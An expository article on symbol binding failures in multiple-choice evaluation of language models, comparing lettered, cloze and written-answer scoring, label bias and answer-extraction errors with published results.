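# Symbol binding failures: when a language model knows an answer but gives the wrong option letter

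## What a model must do to answer with a letter

Symbol binding is the step in a multiple-choice test where a language model links the answer it has picked to that answer's letter. Many tests score only the letter, so a model that picks the right answer but outputs the wrong letter gets the same mark as a model that doesn't know the answer. Anyone reading the score will probably conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

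Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, study the problem with questions like this one:

```
Corn is yellow. What color is corn?
A. grey
B. blue
C. yellow
D. pink
Answer:
```

The question is deliberately easy, since its first sentence gives away the answer. To answer "C", a model must still judge each of the four colours against the question, choose one, and output its label. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, divide the work the same way, into scoring the options, selecting a winner, and binding the winner to a symbol.

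People match an answer to its letter without noticing that they do it. For a language model this is a separate skill, and not every model has it. When Wiegreffe and colleagues asked for the colour without giving options, every model they tested produced the right word, but some of them did badly when the colours were lettered options.

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) introduced the term "multiple choice symbol binding" in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* for the skill of linking an answer to its letter. Their example is a question with the options A) pizza, B) lollipop and C) French beans. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) gave the highest probability to "A", which meant pizza. When the order was reversed, "A" still had the highest probability, though it now meant French beans. Robinson et al. credit a model with symbol binding if it chooses the same food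 whatever the order. This test measures slightly more than the link between food and letter, because a model that is guessing may also change its answer when the order changes.

Each option has content, which is its text, and a label, which is the symbol in front of that text. Symbol binding means linking the content to its label, so that a model that chooses the content outputs that label. A binding failure occurs when the model has settled on the right content but outputs another option's label.

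### The same question in two formats

The corn question above is in the lettered format: the prompt lists the options under labels, and the score depends on the label that the model outputs. The older alternative is the cloze format, named after fill-in-the-blank tests. It leaves the list out and tries each option as an ending:

```
Corn is yellow. What color is corn? Answer: grey
Corn is yellow. What color is corn? Answer: blue
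Corn is yellow. What color is corn? Answer: yellow
Corn is yellow. What color is corn? Answer: pink
```

In the cloze format, the model processes each line separately, and the ending to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. No letters appear, so the model doesn't have to bind an answer to a letter. If a model gets a question right in this format but wrong in the lettered one, a binding failure is an obvious possible cause.

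It is not the only possible cause, because the cloze format changes more than the labels. The options never appear together in the prompt, so the model cannot compare them. The probability of an ending also depends on how common its wording is. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a question asking which of several quotations is from *Macbeth*, where the right line may get a lower probability because Shakespeare's English is rare. Methods exist to correct for this, but none is perfect.

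### Why a model gives the wrong letter

The most familiar cause of a wrong letter is missing knowledge. One question in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a large benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects) asks which pair of inputs an SR latch, a simple memory circuit, does not allow. A model that has learned no electronics cannot identify the correct option, so its letter will be wrong three times out of four even if binding works perfectly.

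*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two causes of a wrong answer: the model does not know the correct option, or it knows the content but picks a symbol it is biased toward. The second is a binding failure, and from outside it looks identical to the first.

That preference is a separate cause, called label bias, in which a model favors some label or list position regardless of the content there. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's 30-billion-parameter Llama model 1,000 MMLU questions, chosen so that each letter was correct 250 times. The model answered "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" 15.8%. Because A always comes first in an ordinary list, a preference for the letter is hard to distinguish from a preference for the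 first position. After further tests, they attributed most of the bias to the letters, though some models also clearly preferred certain positions.

Label bias can cause binding failure. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of each letter as the product of two things, the probability the model gives the option's content and its prior probability for the letter. In an invented example for the corn question, the model gives yellow 0.5 and grey 0.3, and its prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter. Grey at A then scores 0.12 and yellow at C scores 0.10, so the model outputs "A" even though it gives yellow the higher content probability. If the probability of yellow rises to 0.9, the same bias no longer changes the answer. On this account, label bias causes binding failures mainly when the model only weakly favours the right content.

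Researchers disagree about whether weak binding causes label bias or label bias causes binding to fail. Xue and colleagues regard label bias as a symptom of weak binding, in which a model defaults to a particular letter because it cannot find the right one. Wiegreffe and colleagues list label bias as one of several reasons binding fails. Each account could be true of different models. The two causes overlap, so not every wrong letter can be attributed to just one of them.

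Finally, a model may not recognize that the prompt calls for a letter. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, tested 26 small open models and added up the probability that each gave to A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. For 17 of them, the total was effectively zero. The usual scoring rule still records an answer for these models because it picks the most probable of the four letters, however low its probability. Fifteen of the 17 were recorded as choosing the same letter almost every time. In the scored answers, this looks the same as label bias, even though these models gave almost no probability to any of the letters.

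*Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a milder case. When asked for just the letter, early versions of Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote whole paragraphs that contained the correct answer. Its developers treated this as a binding problem and added training examples to fix it. A failure to follow the instruction would explain the behavior at least as well, since the model did not choose a wrong letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports a related problem, in which the most probable letter at the start of a reply is often not the answer the model goes on to write.

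If a model answers "A" to the corn question, the letter alone does not show why. The model may have failed to work out the colour, or worked it out and lost the link to C. It may favour A, or it may have been about to write "A yellow vegetable". Accuracy over a whole test is not much more informative. *PageRecall* (2026) reports a question-answering system with an unremarkable accuracy of 0.840 on 50 questions. Only a count of its letters revealed the problem. It gave 8 As, 8 Bs, 12 Cs and 22 Ds, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly.

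A correct letter is also ambiguous, because a model that always answers "A" is right whenever the correct option is A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) exposes such a model by rotating the options, since the same letter then refers to different content each time. However, a model that picks the same content under every rotation may still be consistently wrong. Separating the causes requires many questions, several versions of one question, or an examination of the model's internals.

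### How a transformer arrives at a letter

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a logit, a raw score for how well that token would fit next. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. In the lettered format, the logits that matter are those of the labels, computed at the final position, the last token of the prompt.

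Small details of the prompt can matter here. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ended their prompts with an opening bracket so that the model would put its probability for each letter on one token instead of spreading it over several near-identical ones.

A language model turns tokens into logits through a stack of layers. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model that Lieberum and colleagues studied, has 80 layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory, because one component can write information there and a later component can read it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector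 at the final position into logits.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. To update a position, a head computes a query there, which roughly describes what to look for, and a key at each position it can read from, which roughly describes what is there. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then takes a third vector, the value, from each position in proportion to its weight and adds the result to the residual stream. In the corn question, a head updating the final position might have a query that matches the key at the third label, "C". It would then add the value from that position, which would raise the logit of "C".

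The other components, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, transform the vector at each position separately. They can strengthen or rework information already at a position, but they cannot copy a letter from earlier in the prompt.

The vector at each position can draw only on that token and the ones before it. "C" comes before "yellow", so the vector at "C" cannot contain anything about that colour. The vector at "yellow" can hold information about the label before it, and the vector at "D" can already reflect that yellow was a good answer. Only positions after "pink" follow the complete list. The model therefore has to link yellow to C somewhere after the label, and there is more than one place where it could make or lose that link.

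### Patching, probes and the logit lens

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. For example, a model might correctly answer two versions of the corn question, one with yellow at A and the other with yellow at B. The experimenter saves the vector at the final position after some layer of the yellow-at-B run, then runs the model on the yellow-at-A version and overwrites the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the model now answers "B", the saved vector carried enough information to decide the letter. Repeating this layer by layer, or head by head, shows where the model chooses the letter.

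Patching is the most direct of these tools because it intervenes in the computation. But experimenters usually copy one piece at a time, so they can miss pieces that matter only in combination. What the experiment tests also depends on the pair of prompts. For example, moving yellow from A to B is a different test from renaming the labels while yellow stays in place.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from a model's internal states. To test whether a model has settled on an option by the end of the list, a researcher collects the vectors at that position for many questions and trains the probe to predict the right option from each vector. If the probe also succeeds on questions it wasn't trained on, the vectors contain that information in a simple form, but the model may not use it. Wong and colleagues warn that a probe can pick up something that merely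 goes along with the decision or follows from it.

The logit lens takes the vector after an intermediate layer and converts it to logits, a step the model normally applies only at the end. This gives a ranking of next tokens at that depth, which shows how the rank of "C" changes from layer to layer. Finding no answer in an early layer is weak evidence that the model hasn't chosen one, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, because the layer may encode the choice in a form that does not yet resemble any token. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two newer variants that try to address this problem. The tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, and the J-lens uses ordinary web text to estimate how a change at one layer affects the final layer.

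### What depends on the letter

Much capability testing uses multiple-choice questions. When Khatun and Brown wrote in early 2024, six of the seven datasets behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used this format, as did 165 of the 214 tasks in BIG-bench. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, still describe such benchmarks as a widely used standard for measuring general intelligence.

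If a model knows an answer but gives the wrong letter, its score in the lettered format understates what it knows. Lieberum and colleagues suspected this of the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which did no better than chance on MMLU when they scored its letters but somewhat better when they scored the text of the answers. Someone comparing it with the 70-billion-parameter version by letters alone would attribute the whole gap to knowledge.

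The risk varies widely across models. Li and colleagues moved the correct answers in MMLU to each letter in turn and measured how much accuracy changed. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy differed between the best and worst letters by 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and by 2.2 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Models that write out long reasoning before answering were barely affected. These figures measure label bias rather than binding itself, but with a swing of 57 points, a small model's letter choices are weak evidence of what it knows.

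## Cloze scores and lettered scores on the same questions

One way to check a doubtful lettered score is to compare it with the same model's cloze score. Researchers have run this comparison on dozens of models. The lettered scores were 30 points higher than the cloze scores on some benchmarks and 30 points lower on others. Binding explains only part of the gap in either direction.

### Four rules for scoring a cloze answer

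A cloze score depends on a rule for comparing texts of different lengths. The probability of an option's text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Every extra token makes the product smaller, so short options have an advantage. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes four rules that evaluators use. In the formulas, q is the prompt with the question, a is the text of an option, and u is a prompt that contains only the word "Answer:".

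```
Raw             ln P(a | q)
Per token       ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
Per character   ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
PMI             ln [ P(a | q) / P(a | u) ]
```

Under each rule, the option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. The second and third rules divide the log-probability by the length of the text. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the probability of a text compared with a prompt that has no question, so an option doesn't score lower just because its wording is rare.

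This example uses an invented question, "What keeps milk cold in a kitchen?", with three options and made-up probabilities. The winner under each rule is in bold.

| | ice | a refrigerator | a bowl of cold water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Characters | 3 | 14 | 20 |
| Log-probability after the question | −3.0 | −3.5 | −6.0 |
| Log-probability after "Answer:" alone | −6.0 | −11.0 | −12.5 |
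| Raw | **−3.0** | −3.5 | −6.0 |
| Per token | −3.0 | −1.75 | **−1.2** |
| Per character | −1.0 | **−0.25** | −0.30 |
| PMI | 3.0 | **7.5** | 6.5 |

Every row uses the same model, which gets the question wrong under the first two rules and right under the other two.

The choice of rule also affects the scores of real models. Gu and colleagues applied all four rules to 15 open base models (models without instruction tuning). On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions, average accuracy was 33.0% with the raw rule and 54.1% with PMI. On PIQA, which asks how to do everyday physical tasks, PMI gave the lowest average, 64.1%, compared with 77.6% for the per-character rule.

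Which format scores higher can depend on the cloze scoring rule, so a report of the gap between them is incomplete unless it names the rule. Llama2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, got 54.8% on OpenBookQA with letters, which is 21 points above its raw cloze score but 3 points below its PMI cloze score.

### GPT-3 and Codex

In 2022 nearly all developers of large language models used cloze scoring for multiple-choice tests. Robinson and colleagues argued that this made the models look worse than they were. Their first comparison used GPT-3 and two models that OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further: InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions, and Codex, which learned from code. Each prompt included five worked examples. These are the accuracies on OpenBookQA, in percent:

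| Model | Raw | Per token | PMI | Lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 35.0 | 46.8 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| InstructGPT | 41.8 | 49.6 | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Codex | 43.0 | 51.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |

GPT-3 scored 16 points lower when answering with letters than under its best cloze rule, while Codex scored 17 points higher. The extra training on code raised the best cloze score by 8 points and the lettered score by 42. Codex had become much better at the lettered format, but it had probably not learned many new answers, since Python files contain little elementary science.

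Robinson and colleagues attribute this to binding and point out that code is full of symbols that stand for something else, such as dictionary keys. Codex was also far more likely to keep choosing the same answer text when they reordered the options. But it may also have improved at comparing options or following the pattern of the examples, and accuracy alone can't separate those skills from binding.

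They then ran Codex on 20 datasets. For each dataset, they gave the cloze format an advantage by using whichever rule scored best on the test questions. With as many worked examples as would fit in the prompt, the lettered format still scored 9.7 points higher on average and was behind on only four datasets.

The largest gap was on Cosmos QA, a reading-comprehension set, where the lettered score was 82.4% and the cloze score was 38.1%. Robinson and colleagues think the cloze score is low because Cosmos QA contains irregular spacing, which makes a correct answer improbable as text. The gap therefore probably has little to do with the lettered format.

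Randomly switching letters in the answer options between upper and lower case lowered Codex's cloze accuracy by 12.4 points on average across three datasets and three scoring rules, but lowered its lettered accuracy by only 1.3 points. Adding random spaces lowered cloze accuracy by 10.3 points and lettered accuracy by 0.5. These changes presumably didn't affect how much science Codex knew, so the cloze score was partly measuring how normal the answers looked. Part of any advantage for lettered scores may come from this weakness in cloze scoring.

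Three of the four datasets where the cloze format did better (AG News, RiddleSense and Winogrande) tend to have short answers, often a single word, so length and wording distort their cloze scores less. The fourth was PIQA, where some options are very long. Robinson and colleagues suggest that long options may be harder to bind to a letter.

### How much the smaller Chinchilla knew

The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla is a standard example of a model whose knowledge doesn't show up in the option letters it chooses. Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, and scored each by option letter and then by answer text. Guessing would give 25%.

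| Chinchilla size | By label | By text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion model's higher score on text is consistent with its letter score understating what it knows, but the implied amount of knowledge is small. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. The 7-billion model's text accuracy of 32% therefore puts k at about 9%. For the 70-billion model, the text score puts k at 53%.

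If the 7-billion-parameter model could bind answers to letters perfectly, its lettered score might rise from 26% to 32%, still less than half the largest model's score. Text scoring has its own faults and may understate what the smaller model knows. But on this evidence, most of the gap between the two models is a difference in knowledge.

### Why OLMES scores every model both ways

By 2024, published scores were hard to compare because developers had switched from cloze to lettered scoring at different times. Gu and colleagues collected published scores for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions. For Llama3-8B, Meta reported 78.6%, while Hugging Face listed 60.2% on its leaderboard. Both said they used 25 examples in the prompt, but Meta had scored the option letters and Hugging Face had scored the answer text. Published scores for Llama2-13B ranged from 48.8% to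 67.6%.

The scoring method affects rankings as well as individual scores. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B were almost level on the leaderboard, at 59.4% and 60.2%, but 11 points apart in Meta's lettered results.

OLMES is a proposed standard for avoiding this confusion. It fixes the prompts, five worked examples and a cloze scoring rule for each of ten benchmarks. Evaluators run each model in both the cloze and lettered formats and keep the higher score on each benchmark.

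This is because each format fails for some models. Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, scored 25.3% with letters on ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, and 80.6% in the cloze format. Llama3-70B, by contrast, scored 93.7% with letters on ARC-Challenge and 69.0% in the cloze format. A model can also go from scoring higher in the cloze format to scoring higher with letters during training.

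Falcon-7B is about as clear a case as this method can produce of a model that had the knowledge but didn't show it in the lettered format. Five examples had shown it that the answer should be a letter, and without letters it ranked the right text first on four questions out of five. It still scores 69.8% under the PMI rule, which largely corrects for a model preferring more natural phrases regardless of the question. With letters, it may have failed to bind its choice to the right letter, or it may have been unable to compare four options in a list. The two scores fit either explanation.

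Keeping the higher score is sensible for ranking models, but it hides a binding problem. A reader who sees only the 80.6% score can't tell that Falcon-7B performs at chance when it answers with letters.

### Benchmarks where the letters do worse

If weak binding were the main reason for a low lettered score, models that bind well should do at least as well with letters on every benchmark. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, show that they don't. They tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the cloze scores used the per-token rule. The averages, in percent, were:

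| Benchmark | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 |

HellaSwag has the most striking reversal. It gives the start of a short description and asks for the most plausible continuation. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a man puts bread in a toaster and pushes down the lever, and the options include taking out the toast and watering the garden. In the cloze format, this is ordinary text prediction, which is what language models are trained to do. The other two benchmarks at the bottom of the table also ask for a kind of continuation.

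Lee and colleagues object that earlier work explains the success of letters by better binding, and that this can't account for benchmarks where cloze scores are higher even in models with strong binding. Their detailed results make it possible to test the objection, because the same models appear on both kinds of benchmark. Here are four of them, all in the lettered format, with accuracy in percent:

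| Model | ARC-Easy, no example | HellaSwag, no example | HellaSwag, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B-Base | 97.8 | 25.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1 | 25.9 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 25.2 | 50.9 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 88.6 | 25.3 | 38.3 |

A model can't score 97.8% on four-option questions unless it reliably links content to letters, at least on those questions. So a general inability to bind doesn't explain why Mistral-Small scores at chance on HellaSwag, and the objection is right to that extent.

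The last column suggests a different cause. A single worked example is unlikely to teach a model symbol binding or everyday knowledge, but it can show the model that the answer should be a letter. The HellaSwag prompt ends with "Completion:" and contains no instruction to answer with a letter, so a model could reasonably start writing out the next sentence. The scoring would still record a letter, as it did for many of the small open models that Khatun and Brown tested.

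Averaged over all 22 models, the lettered score on HellaSwag rises from 34.4% to 62.2% when the prompt includes one example, while the cloze score stays at about 71%. On PIQA, the cloze format's lead shrinks from 17.8 points to 1.0. Most of the reversal therefore seems to come from models that didn't recognize the lettered format. A result from OLMES is consistent with this. With prompts that include five examples and an instruction to choose the best continuation, Llama3-70B scored 89.1% on HellaSwag with letters and 89.5% without.

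Binding could still explain part of the smaller gap that remains. With one example, seven of the 22 models do better on HellaSwag with letters, including all six Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more. Llama-3.1-8B still gets only 50.9% with letters, against 77.3% in the cloze format. ARC options are usually much shorter than HellaSwag's, so a model might link letters to options well on ARC but fail to do so when each option is a whole sentence. Comparing four sentences might also be harder for a model than predicting one. The results rule out binding as a single fixed skill that a model has or lacks, but models may still fail at binding on particular tasks.

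The lack of examples in the prompt also distorts the upper half of the table. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, adding one example raises the average cloze score from 39.7% to 61.5% and cuts the lettered format's lead from about 30 points to 10. For Llama-3.2-1B, adding one example reverses the result, with the lettered score dropping from 51.7% to 30.4% and the cloze score rising from 39.2% to 47.7%.

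Lee and colleagues also argue that the better format depends on the question. They trained a small classifier on the models' results to pick a format for each question. On PIQA, this scored an average of 7.4 points higher than using the better single format for every question.

That gain may come from a leak. The paper describes the classifier's input as including the index of the answer. If this means the correct answer, the classifier can learn to pick the lettered format whenever the correct letter is the one the model always gives. Llama-3.2-1B scored 49.1% on PIQA with letters, about what it would get by repeating one letter, and 76.7% in the cloze format. With a perfect leak, the combined score would be 49.1% plus 76.7% of the remaining questions, or about 88%, which is close to the reported 88.4%. A leak wouldn't affect the averages in the table, because they don't depend on the classifier.

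### Small models before and after compression

A fixed difference between cloze and lettered scores would matter less if both responded in the same way when the model changed. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested whether they do under quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. They scored eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters in both formats at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

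Compression's effects on cloze and lettered accuracy were almost unrelated. Across 64 changes in accuracy, the correlation between the two formats was 0.10, although a correlation of about 0.77 was possible given the measurement noise. The most extreme case was SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, where a model must choose between a correct answer and a made-up one. Compressing the model to 4 bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points under the per-token cloze rule but lowered it by 13.6 points with letters. Its accuracy under the raw cloze rule barely changed.

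Label bias explains some of this. The lettered version of HaluEval puts the correct answer first every time. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% when Abbas and colleagues reversed it, so it was choosing the first option almost regardless of content. Its cloze score, 47.6%, was close to chance. Compressing models to 4 bits made them choose the first option more often in five of eight cases and less often in the other three.

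But Abbas and colleagues also averaged the lettered scores over every rotation of the options, so that each option appeared in every position. The correlation with the cloze results rose only to 0.13, so a preference for certain positions can't fully explain the disagreement.

Most of the 64 changes were small, and some of the eight models can barely use letters; three fell to chance on ARC-Easy in the lettered format. The result may not carry over to larger models. For models of this size, though, it is a mistake to treat the cloze score as knowledge and the lettered score as the same knowledge minus binding failures, because a loss of knowledge would then usually lower both scores.

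### What a gap between the formats can show

The formats differ in several ways besides the letter, and these differences can hide a binding failure or look like one.

Questions that begin "Which of the following" often require comparing the options, which only the lettered format allows. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the list, and Gu and colleagues say cloze scoring can't handle it properly. A similar problem appears with BBQ, a test of social bias that includes ambiguous questions whose correct answer is "unknown". Abbas and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown" on 0.6% of these in the cloze format and 47.8% with letters. This may be partly because "unknown" is an unlikely continuation of a question about two people, even when it is correct.

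Improbable wording also lowers cloze scores, as the experiment with random capitals showed. But continuation tasks favor the cloze format, because they match what the model did in training.

Since these effects work in opposite directions, similar scores don't prove that binding is sound. In the OLMES results, Llama2-7B scored 46.2% on MMLU with letters and 44.4% without. The model may bind well and gain little from seeing the options, or it may lose many answers through bad binding and win back about as many by comparing the options.

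When a model gets a question right in the cloze format and wrong with letters, the cause may be a binding failure, but this pattern can also arise by chance. A model that guesses independently in both formats will produce it on 0.25 × 0.75, or nearly 19%, of four-option questions.

A gap between the two scores is most informative when the cloze score is far above chance under several scoring rules, the lettered score is near chance, the prompt includes examples answered with letters, and the task is not a continuation task. Falcon-7B on ARC-Easy meets all four conditions. Its result shows that a lettered score can badly understate what a model knows. It doesn't show that the model had picked the right option when it gave the wrong letter, because the model doesn't choose from a list in the cloze format.

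A hybrid format comes closer to isolating the effect of the letters. It lists the options in the prompt, as a lettered test does, but scores the text of each option instead of its letter. Gu and colleagues note that hybrid scores usually fall between the other two, but they leave the format out of OLMES because few evaluators use it. If a model did well in the hybrid format and badly with letters, a binding failure would be a much more likely explanation, since the model would have seen the same options both times.

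## The scored letter and the answer the model writes

Evaluators usually take a shortcut and record the option letter with the highest logit, without letting the model write anything. This suits a base model that has just seen five worked examples, because a letter is then the obvious next token. A chat model, which has been further trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, may begin its reply with something other than a letter. Evaluators can instead let it write a full reply and then work out which option it chose.

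The two methods can disagree even when the model knows the answer. Suppose a chat model gets the corn question, with yellow at C, and has these invented probabilities for the first token of its reply:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sure | 0.900 |
| The | 0.070 |
| A | 0.020 |
| C | 0.006 |
| B | 0.002 |
| D | 0.002 |

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with "Sure! Corn is yellow, so the answer is C." First-token scoring ignores openers such as "Sure" and "The", compares only the probabilities of the four option letters as the first token, and records the most likely one, which here is "A". The model is marked wrong even though its written answer gives the right colour and the right letter.

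The letter scored at the first token is arguably the answer the model would give if it had to start with a letter. The written answer can follow a preamble that may have influenced it, so an evaluator who compares the two is comparing different answers. For example, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes a reply that wrongly states that the least common multiple of 4 and 10 is 40 before giving "(C) 40". The first-token letter is scored before the model has written any such statement.

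### How often early chat models disagreed with their own letters

*My Answer is C* compared the two methods on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from the French company Mistral. The MMLU prompts told the models to give only a single letter. A mismatch is a question where the first-token letter and the written reply pointed to different choices. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
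|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama2-70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

Llama2-7B's written answer differed from its first-token letter on half the questions, but scoring the written answers instead of the letters changed its accuracy by only 6 points. In the other mismatches, either both answers were wrong or the gains and losses cancelled out. The mismatch rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows beyond what its letters show, although it matters a great deal for studying individual answers.

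On 414 opinion-survey questions, which have no correct answer, the mismatch ranged from 66.2% for Llama2-7B to 13.3% for Llama2-70B. Refusals were an important cause, and Llama2-7B refused about half of these questions. A considerable share had other causes, including openings such as "Sure", but the paper gives no separate percentage for such openings. Llama2-7B also refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" subject, yet first-token scoring still recorded a letter for each one.

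The wording of the prompt could also produce apparent label bias. When the prompt included a dummy example ending in "Answer: C", first-token scoring recorded "C" for Llama2-70B about 85% of the time, although the model's written answers were spread more evenly. When the prompt had no example and instructed the model to start with a letter, first-token scoring recorded "C" 32% of the time.

### Which answer is more stable

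Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether written answers hold up better when the prompt changes. They measured the entropy of a model's answers over repeated runs:

```
H = −Σ P(a) log2 P(a)
```

Here P(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it divides its answers evenly among four options. With the options shuffled, Llama2-7B had an entropy of 1.04 for its first-token answers and 0.68 for its written answers. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. Mistral-7B scored 0.52 on both, and it most often followed the instruction to begin with the letter.

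Gemma-7B's accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% judged by the first token and 50.8% judged by its written answers. It usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter was the third token. Scoring that token instead made the answers only slightly more stable. For Gemma-7B and Llama2-7B, written answers also showed less label bias than first-token answers, even after the first-token answers were corrected with a method from Zheng and colleagues. An unstable first-token letter is therefore poor evidence of weak binding in a chat model, unless the model normally starts its replies with the letter.

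But written answers don't always give the better score. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared five methods on questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language: scoring labels, option texts, ratings or the similarity of text embeddings, and marking free answers by hand. Label scoring did best for three of the four models. For the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free answers did slightly better, and even scoring the option texts beat label scoring. The test had only 20 to 40 items for each kind of language, but it is a reason not to treat either the letter or the written answer as the model's "real" choice.

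### Errors in reading a written answer

Converting a written reply into an option can also introduce errors. The simplest method is to search for a text pattern, such as a capital letter followed by a full stop. In *My Answer is C*, pattern matching identified the chosen option in only 55% of survey replies on average, and in 25% of Llama2-7B's. The paper's classifier, trained on hand-labelled replies, got 99% right.

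A pattern used to extract the answer letter can make a correct reply look like a binding failure. Suppose a model answers the corn question with "A. grey is wrong, because corn is yellow." A rule that accepts an opening letter followed by punctuation will record "A", even though the model mentioned that option only to reject it. The reply then appears to pair the right content with the wrong letter. If the model just writes "yellow", the rule finds no letter.

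Evaluators differ in how they handle replies without a letter. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 345,600 answers to a multilingual version of MMLU. Its main extraction patterns matched 94.1% of them, and a looser rule matched another 4.3%. The remaining 1.5% had no extractable option, and the study scored them as wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) excludes such replies, which occurred when Gemma-3 gave a computed value instead of a letter. If 1.5% of replies are unreadable, they hardly affect a comparison of two models' accuracy, but they could easily outnumber rare binding failures.

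Adding more patterns doesn't fully solve the problem. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a procedure that adds "So the correct choice is" to the prompt and applies 12 patterns to the model's response. If these fail, it searches for the text of an option, and as a last resort forces the model to output a valid label. Extraction errors were still common with this procedure.

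Another approach is to have a second language model read the reply. *xFinder* (2024) presents a model built to extract the final answer from the sentence that contains it. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that model-based extractors sometimes overlook contradictions or solve the question themselves. These errors could hide a binding failure. If a model writes "A. yellow" when yellow is option C, an extractor that solves the question itself may record C. The multilingual MMLU study used a model to judge whether answers were correct, but went back to matching letters after human checks showed that the model gave credit too freely.

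*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes removing the options. The model writes a free answer, and a second model checks it against a reference answer. This method agreed with human grading better than multiple choice did, and it changed the rankings of several models. It also makes binding failures impossible, since there are no letters. But a model that does better this way didn't necessarily have a binding problem, because removing the options changes the task as well as the form of the answer, as it does in cloze scoring.

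### Closer agreement in newer models

The large mismatches of 2024 no longer describe chat models in general. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, checked letter scores against written answers as part of a study of misleading hints in prompts. Several tokens can spell the same letter, for instance with or without a space in front, so they combined the logits z of these variants into one score per letter:

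```
score(C) = ln [ exp(z of "C") + exp(z of " C") ]
```

The highest-scoring letter matched the written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts for five instruction-tuned models and a series of 7- to 13-billion-parameter checkpoints from different stages of chat training. Adding fused tokens such as "(B" changed the scored answer on at most 5% of prompts.

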